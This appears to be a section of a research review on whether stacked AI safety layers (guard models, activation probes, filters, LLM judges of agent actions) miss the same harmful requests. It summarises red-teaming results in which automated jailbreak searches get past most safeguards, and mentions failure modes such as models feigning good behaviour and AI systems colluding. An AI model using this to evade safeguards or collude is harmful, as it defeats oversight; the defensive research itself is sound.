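Suppose that a feature occurs in a share q of harmful requests. Let sᵢ be the probability that layer i stops a request but would miss it if the feature were added. If the features satisfy the lattice condition, every combination of them is possible, and adding a feature never makes a layer stronger, then

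Cov(X₁, X₂) ≥ (q / (1 − q)) × s₁ × s₂.

In the example with ciphers, rare languages and fictional framings, a cipher occurs in 5.13% of requests and defeats both layers. Each layer stops 90% of requests and would miss all of those if a cipher were added, so s₁ = s₂ = 0.9. The covariance is therefore at least 0.054 × 0.81, or 4.4 percentage points. Adding the product rule's 1% gives a joint miss rate of at least 5.4%. This bound equals the exact rate because the cipher is the only feature that affects both layers.

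Because s₁ and s₂ each concern a single layer, a developer could estimate them in separate tests. In each test, the developer would add a cipher to requests that the layer stops and count how many then get through it. Together with q, these estimates would give a lower bound on the covariance, and the developer wouldn't have to run both layers on the same requests. They would still have to justify the theorem's conditions, which is harder than running the tests.

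The bound can also be far below the actual covariance. It uses only the most influential feature, so it misses most of the covariance when many features each contribute a little. It is zero if no feature can change both layers' results. If ciphers occurred in only one request in a thousand, with s₁ and s₂ still at 0.9, the bound would be only 0.08 percentage points.

### What is another layer still worth?

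A large coupling ratio does not mean that the second layer is useless. As *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out, adding layer 2 to layer 1 lowers the share of harmful requests that get through by

p₁ × (1 − P(layer 2 misses, given that layer 1 missed)).

For two layers with the same miss rate p, this reduction equals (1 − φ)p(1 − p), so correlation shrinks it in proportion to φ. With two 10% layers and φ = 0.3, the second layer lowers the miss rate by 6.3 percentage points instead of the 9 expected under independence. The developer keeps 70% of the expected benefit, although 3.7 times as many harmful requests get through as the product rule predicts. The coupling ratio is the right measure for checking a claim about the stack's miss rate, but the reduction is more useful for deciding whether to add the layer.

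A correlated layer can be a better choice than an independent one. If the first layer misses 10% of requests, a second layer that also misses 10% and has φ = 0.3 with the first lets through 37% of the requests the first missed. An independent second layer that misses half of all requests lets through 50% of the requests the first missed.

Later layers usually add less. In the hard-request example, the second layer lowers the joint miss rate by 3.6 percentage points, the third by 1.3 and the fourth by 1.0. Each new layer may also stop harmless requests that the others allowed. Whether the fourth layer is worth adding depends on how many harmless requests it stops, what it costs to run and how much harm would result if one more harmful request in a hundred got through.

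Adding a layer has no benefit only when the new layer misses every request that the existing stack misses. If the layers have equal miss rates, this requires φ = 1. If the rates are unequal, it can happen at a much lower φ, and the benefit of adding the second layer depends on which layer was there first. Suppose one layer misses 1% of requests and another misses those same requests plus a further 9%. Adding the stronger layer to the weaker one cuts the miss rate from 10% to 1%, but adding the weaker layer to the stronger one leaves it at 1%.

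## Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Many layers in a modern stack are language models, or classifiers built from them. Most research on whether these models err on the same inputs uses exam questions and other tasks with known answers, because researchers can run many models on the same items and compare their errors.

### Models from different developers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would give 13% and 33%. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models that chose independently would agree more often than that.

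Two models from the same company agreed more often than two from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. Agreement also rose with the models' accuracy, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company. Choosing the most accurate models for a stack therefore also means choosing those with the most similar errors.

These figures describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong. A safeguard has only two verdicts, so two layers that miss the same request always make the same error. The important quantity is how often both layers miss the same request, the joint miss rate, which these figures do not give.

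*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure closer to φ. The measure is the agreement between two models beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show, divided by the largest possible excess. For yes-or-no verdicts from two equally accurate models, it equals φ if each model puts all its probability on one answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Again, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

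They also asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between marks and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). This is probably because judges accept answers they would have given themselves, including wrong ones. A safeguard that did the same would miss the errors it shares with the system it checks.

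### Larger panels and newer models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average φ between two models' errors was 0.39, with individual pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60.

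All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Each model's error rate was close to a third, so if their errors were independent, we would expect only 0.04 such items. By the measure introduced earlier, the nine models are equivalent to about 2.6 independent layers. Kohli reports 2.2, using a formula for averaging votes. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

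Even in a large pool, every model can fail on the same problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3%. The excess suggests that there is a small set of problems that no model can solve, like the floor of unstoppable requests in the previous section. However, with only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

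The pattern also holds for questions without fixed answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

### Does a different model family help?

Choosing models from different families lowers the correlation, but usually not by much. Chen compared 15 models on two sets of questions. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared 15 models with publicly available weights. They used two kinds of activation probe to read from each model whether a claim is true.

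| Errors compared | φ within a family | φ across families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first kind of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second kind of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Of these experiments, the one by Gorbett and colleagues most resembles a stack of safeguards, because it measured how often two models accept the same false claim, much as two layers might pass the same harmful request. With the first kind of probe, this joint error was 9.8% of false claims for pairs from the same family and only slightly lower, 8.9%, for pairs from different families. With the second kind, it was 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for cross-family pairs. About half of the joint error came from the product of the two models' separate error rates, which a lower φ doesn't change. The cross-family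 pairs also included some weaker models. When Gorbett and colleagues left out families with only one model, the joint error for the second probe was 8.4% for both types of pair.

In the running example of two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests, lowering φ from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. A second layer from the same family would do equally well if it missed 6.5% of requests instead of 10%. A developer who picks a weaker model for diversity can easily end up with a higher joint miss rate.

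Reading a model's activations did not produce more independent errors either. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers, after adjusting the cut-offs so that both methods accepted the same number of claims. Two probes both accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for two models' answers. The probes did better almost entirely because they were more accurate, since the correlation between errors (φ) was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the answers.

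### Two copies of the same model

Bhardwaj and colleagues changed one model while holding the rest of the system fixed, which none of the comparisons so far does. Their experiment had 18,000 missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. One AI agent worked on each mission and handed over to a second, and fixed code decided whether each agent had followed its rules. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same company in another 6,000, and a model from another company in the remaining 6,000.

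| Second agent's model | First / second agent fails | Both fail | Product rule | Both fail, where either fails | φ | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39% / 37% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90% | 0.92 | 784 |
| Same company (Ministral 8B) | 39% / 51% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 74% | 0.75 | 131 |
| Other company (Gemma 3 12B) | 38% / 37% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79% | 0.82 | 107 |

When both agents ran the same model, at least one failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those. Using two different models cut the odds ratio to about a sixth or a seventh of its value. It made no reliable difference whether the two models came from the same company or different ones. The odds ratio was slightly lower with the other company's model, though the difference could be due to chance, while φ was higher. This is the reversal mentioned earlier, and it arose because Ministral 8B failed much more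 often than its partner.

Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted before the experiment that dependence would fall at both steps, and they report that the prediction for the second step failed. The experiment used only one model for each kind of replacement, so the result is weak evidence about vendors in general.

The first agent may have made the second fail by giving it bad input. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also ran smaller tests in which the agents never saw each other's output. Failures were still strongly dependent, and using a different model again reduced the dependence. Even in the weakest case, the odds ratio was above 18. In one of these tests, they also kept two agents on the same model throughout while changing a third agent's model. The dependence between the unchanged pair stayed the same, so some other difference between the runs is unlikely to explain the results.

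The new models also differed in ability, so the experiment doesn't show whether dependence fell because they reason differently or because they are better or worse at particular tasks. The missions came from only six task generators in retail and finance, and a kind of task that is hard for most models would raise every correlation in the table.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) supports the main finding on a different task, estimating unknown quantities. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Models from the same family did not have clearly more similar errors than models from different families.

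The coupling ratio can be much larger when strong agents rarely fail. In another run of the handoff, Bhardwaj and colleagues used Grok 4.5 as the first agent. Grok failed on 1.7% of missions and the second agent on 5.9%, but the second agent failed on all 33 missions where Grok did. The two failed together about 17 times as often as the product rule predicts, though here too some of the first agent's failures may have caused the second's.

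### Shared difficulty or a shared model?

Two stages that use the same model may fail together because of the model, or because some inputs are hard for any model. Li separated these explanations in the two-stage network traffic system described earlier, using six open models and two datasets. Errors at the two stages were nearly independent on one dataset, with an average correlation of 0.01, but had an average correlation of 0.58 on the other.

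Li then ran the first stage with one model and the second with another, on the same traffic. Using different models should have reduced the dependence if sharing a model caused it. In a repeat of the measurement on the second dataset, the correlation was 0.513 with the same model at both stages and 0.509 with different models. It fell to 0.006 when Li shuffled the records so that the two stages judged different traffic. Some traffic was therefore hard for every model at both stages.

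In an earlier version of the experiment, Li found an average correlation of 0.78 and attributed it to the shared model. But the second stage's labels were the first stage's categories under other names. When the specific label determines the broad category, an error on the category guarantees an error on the label. The correlation then reaches the highest value that the two error rates allow, whatever the models have learned. After Li gave the second stage its own task, the average across both datasets fell to the 0.30 reported earlier. Incorrect labels can also distort tests of safeguards. If a test set marks a harmless request as harmful, two accurate layers will both appear to miss it.

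Li's result seems to conflict with that of Bhardwaj and colleagues, who found that sharing a model mattered a great deal. The difference may come from the kind of work the models did. Two copies of a model that handle the same mission can make the same errors, even accidental ones. Li trained the two stages separately for different tasks, so they have less in common beyond the input.

Other researchers have found that difficulty explains little of the correlation between models' errors. Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, so that only this measure of difficulty could still produce a correlation. The average φ fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

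Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "difficulty". Li uses it for anything about an input that makes different models fail on it. A false belief that every model learned from the same web pages would count, even if people found the question easy. Kohli would not count it. The theorems need only difficulty in Li's broader sense, so the distinction does not change the joint miss rate. It does affect the remedy, because different training data might correct a shared false belief but cannot make an ambiguous request clear.

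### Training methods with the same weaknesses

The same question arises for the methods that make a model safe in the first place. Dung and Mai, whose ten-technique calculation appeared earlier, examined seven real or proposed techniques:

- RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rewards answers that people prefer.
- RLAIF replaces the human raters with an AI that follows written principles.
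- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgments.
- Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters the activation patterns behind a behaviour.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results.

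They compared these with seven failure modes, conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The table follows their discussion of each technique.

| Failure mode | Techniques at risk |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification, perhaps debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate, Scientist AI |
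| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, perhaps iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate, perhaps iterated amplification and Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
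| Safety training generalises dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six weaknesses, and RLHF has five of them. These three techniques are also the cheapest and the easiest to fit into current practice. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, the risk of dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

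If these failure modes meet the conditions given earlier for the features of a request, the techniques' failures are positively associated, but the table doesn't show how strongly. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they did not measure how often any technique fails. The number of shared failure modes is a poor guide to the strength of the association. Six shared conditions that each arise once in a million cases add almost nothing to the joint failure rate, but one that arises in 5% of cases and defeats both techniques makes that rate at least 5%.

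### Safeguards built from the model they protect

If a developer fine-tunes a copy of a chatbot to screen the chatbot's incoming requests, the filter and the chatbot's own refusal training both rely on much the same knowledge to detect harmful requests. This arrangement is closer to the identical agents of Bhardwaj and colleagues than to Li's separate stages, so the two safeguards will probably miss many of the same requests. Separate training may reduce the overlap, but φ could easily be higher than the 0.26 to 0.46 found between model families.

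A shared base model may be less of a problem for a safeguard with a different task. Li found no measurable extra dependence when two separately trained stages used the same base model. But that experiment used network records and models with at most 32 billion parameters. It is not known whether a filter for harmful text would behave the same way.

There is no evidence on how often an activation probe misses a request that its own model also fails to refuse. Gorbett and colleagues paired probes on two different models, so their comparison does not measure this.

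If two candidate filters are equally accurate, the one with a different base model is probably the better choice. Dung and Mai list collusion as a failure mode, and if copies of one model are more likely to collude, that is another reason to prefer a different base model. Ordinary tests would not reveal this risk, since none of the experiments described here gave one model an incentive to let another's error pass.

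## Do stacked AI safeguards miss the same harmful requests?

The experiments on models' shared errors mostly used questions and tasks unrelated to safety. Two 2026 studies mentioned earlier tested actual safeguards on the same harmful inputs. One attacked a stack of safeguards around a chatbot. The other tested checks on AI agents against a fixed set of dangerous actions, which nobody adapted to fool the checks.

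### Seven safeguards around a chatbot

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak refusal training. They took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and ran an automated search, three times with different random seeds, for wordings that would get a harmful answer. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the safeguard and an AI grader judged the model's answer harmful.

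| Safeguard | How it works | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model | A separate AI classifier checks the prompt and the answer | 3% | 26% |
| Perturbation aggregator | The model answers several garbled copies of the prompt, and the majority decides | 65% | 20% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 26% |
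| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks odd-looking text without using a model | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations nearer the model's input | 75% | 15% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 39% |

Five of the seven safeguards made no detectable difference to the attack. Some of them work well against less determined users. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of the requests in their original wording, but none of the versions the search had tuned against it.

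In such an experiment, two safeguards can "fail together" in three senses. The same requests may get through both when an attacker tunes separate prompts to each safeguard. Both may miss the same prompts when they judge an identical set, as the equation for φ and the joint miss rate requires. Or both may fail when the attacker targets the whole stack at once, which is the situation a developer faces. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three and point out that none of these results determines the others. For example, two safeguards might each miss the same request, but only in wordings that the other would catch.

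### Separate attacks on the same requests

With separately tuned attacks, the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model had φ between 0.49 and 0.65. Two runs of the attack on the model with no safeguards had an average φ of 0.62, based on three estimates from 0.56 to 0.66. Only five of the 15 pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.03. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any of these pairs shares more failures than two attacks on the unprotected model do, although the pairs' φ values alone would suggest large shared blind spots.

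Grading errors do not seem to explain this result. One of the two researchers relabelled 618 answers, mostly ones on which the grader had given inconsistent verdicts or none, and labelled more of them harmful than the grader had. With the human labels, φ between unprotected runs was 0.59, and no pair had a higher value.

Much of the agreement reflects which requests the model will answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each request's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded on it without safeguards. Adjusting for difficulty lowered the average φ from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. The drop was 48% for a second attack, in which another AI model rewrote the requests. On Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model of the same size that refuses far more readily, the drop was 34%.

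The correlation left after this adjustment may not come from the safeguards either. Three runs per request measure difficulty only roughly, so adjusting for that measure removes only part of the effect of difficulty. On Llama-2, there was also no stable baseline to compare the pairs with, because the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests and the three estimates of φ between unprotected runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50.

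### The same prompts for every safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed next gave all seven safeguards the same 800 prompts from the searches. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, the token-anomaly filter blocked 7, and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. Because the first two blocked nothing, the outcome with either one depends only on whether the model itself gives a harmful answer. Their φ is therefore exactly 1, both with each other and with the model running without a safeguard.

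A high φ between two such layers reflects how the model they surround behaves, and does not show that two working detectors miss the same requests. The filters' and probes' cut-offs let through about 99% of ordinary instructions, and stricter cut-offs might have produced different correlations.

Three safeguards did change many outcomes. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts, which left too few misses for an informative correlation. The refusal-priming prompt let 71% of the attacks succeed and the perturbation aggregator let 57% succeed, and the φ between them was about 0.4. By the two-layer equation, about 50% of the prompts succeed against both, compared with 41% under independence. Part of this excess comes from prompts that the model would have refused without either safeguard.

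A safeguard can also block many prompts but add almost no protection. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its φ with no safeguard was 0.965. Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A developer who saw only the 64% block rate would overestimate how much protection the probe added.

### Attacking the whole stack

Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked whole stacks of safeguards on Vicuna. They compared the results with the overlap of the separate attacks, which is the share of requests on which every safeguard had failed when attacked alone. The last column shows the product of the success rates in the first table.

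| Stack | Measured | Overlap of separate attacks | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 72% | 65% | 53% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 55% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 55% |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation aggregator | 66% | 59% | 48% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 14% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 0.4% |

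Without the guard model, the six-layer stack let through four times as many attacks as the product rule predicts, but most of this error comes from multiplying the wrong rates. Vicuna resists 26% of the attacks by itself, and each safeguard's success rate already includes that resistance, so the product rule counts it six times. For six layers that did nothing, the rule would predict that 0.74⁶, or 16%, of attacks get through, close to the 14% it predicts for the real layers.

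If we count the model's resistance once, and multiply only by the share of successful attacks that each safeguard lets through, the prediction rises to about 62%, at the upper end of the measured rate's 95% interval (51% to 62%). The six-layer result is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards themselves fail together, and better evidence that a developer must separate what a safeguard stops from what the model would have refused anyway.

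The overlap column has a similar flaw. An attack with a random element sometimes fails by chance, and a chance failure in any of the separate runs removes that request from the overlap. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests and have a φ of 0.62, so both succeed on only about 67%. The overlap for the two probes is also 67%, although the probes together stopped nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between the overlap and the measured rate to interactions between safeguards, but for the pairs, the randomness of the search seems enough to explain it.

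None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-layer stack did better than its strongest layer, the perturbation aggregator, with attack success rates of 57% and 65% respectively. Adding the guard model lowered the stack's rate to 2.3%, but the guard model alone had a rate of 3.0%, and the difference between the two is too small to distinguish from chance. On Llama-2, 6.3% of attacks got through the six layers, slightly more than the 5.3% that got past the refusal-priming prompt alone, and none of 300 attacks got through all seven layers.

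The guard model's effectiveness depended on the attack. It let through 19% of requests under the second attack, even though that attack tried only a thirtieth as many prompts as the first. The second attack succeeded on 22% of requests with no safeguards at all, so the guard model gave almost no protection against it. The 2% figure for the full stack probably depends just as heavily on the first attack.

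### Harmless requests

If false alarms are positively associated, a stack should refuse fewer harmless requests than independence predicts. To test this, Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. When each of the seven safeguards was tested alone, at least one led to a refusal on 60% of the prompts, compared with the 81% expected if refusals were independent. Some of the overlap again comes from the model itself, since Vicuna refuses 8% of these prompts without any safeguards. If every safeguard keeps those refusals and we count them once, independence predicts about 68%. This is still above 60%, so the refusals overlap more than chance would suggest.

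The assembled stack refused 83%. It refused 23 prompts that no safeguard refused alone, because some safeguards change the input to others. The refusal-priming prompt alters the model's instructions, and the perturbation aggregator replaces the user's prompt with garbled copies, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes separately. The inequality for false alarms still holds for the layers' results within the stack, but testing the layers separately does not measure those results.

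On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them, the stack refused 398. With Llama-2, it refused every harmless prompt in both sets, although Llama-2 alone already refuses half of the first set. A stack like this would be unusable in a product. Its miss rate is low partly because it refuses almost anything that resembles a harmful request.

### An earlier version with the opposite result

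An earlier version of the study reported φ of 0.30 to 0.75 for the same 15 pairs and concluded that safeguards with different mechanisms fail on overlapping inputs. That version was based on a single run and did not compare the pairs with attacks on the unprotected model. Its searches could also share random numbers, so if two safeguards neither blocked nor changed anything, the search took the same steps against both and their failures matched for that reason alone.

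The cut-offs also changed. The earlier version set them on the same 100 harmless prompts it later used to count false refusals. Setting them on 805 unrelated instructions instead raised the success rate against the token-anomaly filter from 35% to 64%, so much of the filter's apparent strength came from a cut-off fitted to the test prompts.

In the earlier version, no attack got through the six assembled layers, although the overlap of the separate attacks was 19%. In the later version, 57% got through, more than the overlap of 47%. The later search starts from prompts that already work on the unprotected model and faces looser filters, which probably explains most of the reversal. The earlier attacks seem to have failed because the search was limited rather than because the stack was strong.

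### Rules and judges for AI agents

The rule layer in Yang's experiment is a set of 174 text patterns and uses no AI model. The four judges are GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Every layer assessed the same 1,119 actions that an AI agent might take, such as deleting a database, and should have blocked 560 of them.

This design avoids two problems of the chatbot experiment. The judges assess the action itself, so another model's refusals don't affect their miss rates. The actions are also fixed, so a random search can't affect how similar two layers look. However, the results apply only to these actions and not to an attacker who knows the layers.

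The Haiku and Opus judges each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5%). If they failed independently, about 6 actions (1.1%) would get past both, but 29 (5.2%) did. The rule layer missed 13.4% of all dangerous actions and 12% of those that Opus missed. Seven actions (1.3%) got past both the rules and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if the two failed independently.

These figures count a referral to a human reviewer as a stop. The next table uses the stricter count, in which a referral is a miss. The expected numbers come from multiplying the layers' miss rates.

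| Stack | Expected joint misses | Actual joint misses | Effective number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and one judge (4 pairs) | 8–15 | 7–14 | 1.86–2.09 |
| Two judges (6 pairs) | 6–15 | 27–53 | 1.22–1.44 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.6 | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 0.2 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 0.02 | 2 | 2.77 |

Complete overlap would give effective numbers between 1.01 and 1.17 for these stacks. The four judges together are equivalent to fewer than two independent layers, and they all miss the same action about 120 times as often as the product rule predicts. The rule layer stopped 17 of the 19 actions that got past all four judges, close to the share it stops overall.

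Yang also measured how many missed actions a new layer stopped when added to each of the four possible trios of judges. Summed across the trios, the rule layer stopped 86 actions that the judges had missed, while the remaining judge stopped 22. The rule layer stopped more even though its own miss rate was about the same as a typical judge's.

The split between rules and judges remained when Yang collected the judgments again with fixed model versions. Yang repeated the collection because the provider had answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.8. Individual miss rates changed a lot. For example, Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21 because Sonnet 4.6 missed far fewer actions than the newer Sonnet 5. But the effective numbers hardly changed, at 1.20 to 1.37 for two judges and 1.88 to 2.18 for a judge with the rules. A fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek,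 overlapped with the other four about as much as they did with one another.

### Referrals to a human

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human instead of blocking them. The other layers each did so 2 to 17 times. If referrals count as stops, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the actions and had a φ of 0.15 to 0.25 with the other judges. If they count as misses, it missed 9.8% and had a φ of at least 0.33 with each of them. Counting referrals as misses also raises the number of actions that got past all four judges from 5 to 19.

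Yang lists five conclusions that changed depending on whether referrals counted as stops, and in every case counting them favoured the judge that referred the most actions. The right count depends on whether a reviewer examines the referred actions and how often the reviewer lets one through. The study had no human reviewers, so it can't show which count is right. A developer without human reviewers should use the stricter figures, which don't count referrals as stops.

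### Did the rules and judges fail independently?

A correlation near zero in a small sample does not establish independence. Yang therefore tried to show that the odds ratio for each pair of the rule layer and a judge lies between 0.5 and 2, where 1 means independence. When referrals were counted as stops, none of the four pairs passed this test. Three could not have passed even with an odds ratio of exactly 1, because the sample was too small. The interval for the rules and GPT-5.5 ran from 0.31 to 10.02, which is compatible with strong dependence in either direction.

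All four pairs passed a looser test, which required φ to be within 0.3 of zero. But GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed, even though their odds ratio of 8.5 shows clear dependence. Yang had said in advance that passing would be uninformative if a dependent pair could also pass, and therefore reports only that the study detected no dependence.

The pooled figures may also understate the dependence. The actions come from three collections, and comparing them only within the same collection raises all four odds ratios, from a range of 0.72 to 2.19 to a range of 1.74 to 3.96. None of the adjusted ratios is statistically significant, but all are above 1, the direction of joint failure. Pooling probably lowers the correlation because the rules do worst on cloud services and other infrastructure, where some of the judges do well. A developer whose agents work on only one kind of task would not get this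 reduction.

Infrastructure actions also show that independence helps little when a layer is inaccurate. The rule layer misses 53% of the dangerous actions, so even if it fails independently of a judge, it lets through about half of what the judge missed. When Yang ran the rules and the three Claude judges on risky shell scripts collected by another team, every layer missed most of them. The rule layer missed 77%, and the overlap between its misses and each judge's was only about halfway between complete overlap and what independence would produce.

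The rule layer and the DeepSeek judge showed no significant correlation in their misses, but their false alarms overlapped. Each stopped 17 of 246 harmless actions, and 6 of those were the same, where independence predicts about 1. All six were infrastructure commands that resemble an attack. The rule layer shared at most one false alarm with any other judge, so the overlap may be specific to DeepSeek.

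### Classifiers combined with probes

Developers have reported how well combined safeguards perform, but have said little about how often the parts fail together. Cunningham and colleagues tested an activation probe and two external classifiers of different sizes on about 7,000 exchanges from human jailbreak attempts. They averaged the scores of two detectors at a time and counted an attack as stopped if the average passed a cut-off. The probe and the larger classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than the two external classifiers did together.

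The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's scores did, even though the probe was trained on the verdicts of a different classifier, which might have taught it the same mistakes. But rank correlation compares how two detectors order all the attempts, while the joint miss rate depends only on the attempts that fall below both cut-offs, so two detectors could order most attempts differently and still miss the same few.

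The comparison also slightly favours combinations, because the researchers chose each pair's weights using the same exchanges they tested the pair on. For the best pair, however, equal weights did nearly as well.

In the company's production design, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the system refuses. Paid testers found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. Combining safeguards therefore does not have to produce refusal rates as high as those of the seven-layer Vicuna stack, although ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline requests than the test sets Alotaibi and Ahmed used.

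*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) combines a probe with a second AI model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the second model, a Gemini model instructed to classify them. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone on a measure that weights false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily, but the margins of error are wide. Miss rates, reported separately, varied greatly with the type of attack.

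| Type of harmful request | Probe misses | Gemini 2.5 Flash misses |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests that an AI model has disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

These figures give a partial estimate of the dependence. If the five types were equally common, the probe would miss 16.5% of requests and Gemini 11.5%, and the product rule would give a joint miss rate of 1.9%. But both detectors do worst on the last two types, so even if they missed independently within each type, the joint miss rate would be 2.7%, about 40% higher than the product rule gives. Any positive dependence within a type would raise the rate further.

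For short requests, both miss rates are 8.6%, so the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 8.6%. Neither Kramár and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues report the joint rate for any type of request in their main results. Each team ran its detectors on the same inputs, so it could have counted joint misses without collecting new data.

### Difficulty or mechanism?

The chatbot and agent studies agree that AI-based layers do not fail independently, and that a layer's miss rate when tested alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to the stack. Both recommend testing the assembled stack. They differ on whether correlations between pairs of layers can help a developer choose which to use. Yang thinks they can, because the gap between rules and judges was large. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no differences they could distinguish from noise, apart from those caused by one very strong layer.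 Their experiment could not have reproduced Yang's main result, because their only non-model filter blocked almost nothing.

Neither study can show why the failures coincide. Some requests may be hard for any detector, or two safeguards may share a weakness that a different design would avoid. To separate these explanations, both studies estimate how hard each request is and check whether failures are still correlated among equally hard requests. But the difficulty estimates are based on the behaviour of AI systems that may share the same weakness.

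Alotaibi and Ahmed adjust for difficulty using the attack's success against the unprotected model. But a wording that stops the model from refusing may also mislead a probe. Because such a wording succeeds without safeguards, they would class the request as easy to attack and attribute the probe's failure to that. The adjustment can therefore remove the effect of a shared mechanism along with that of difficulty.

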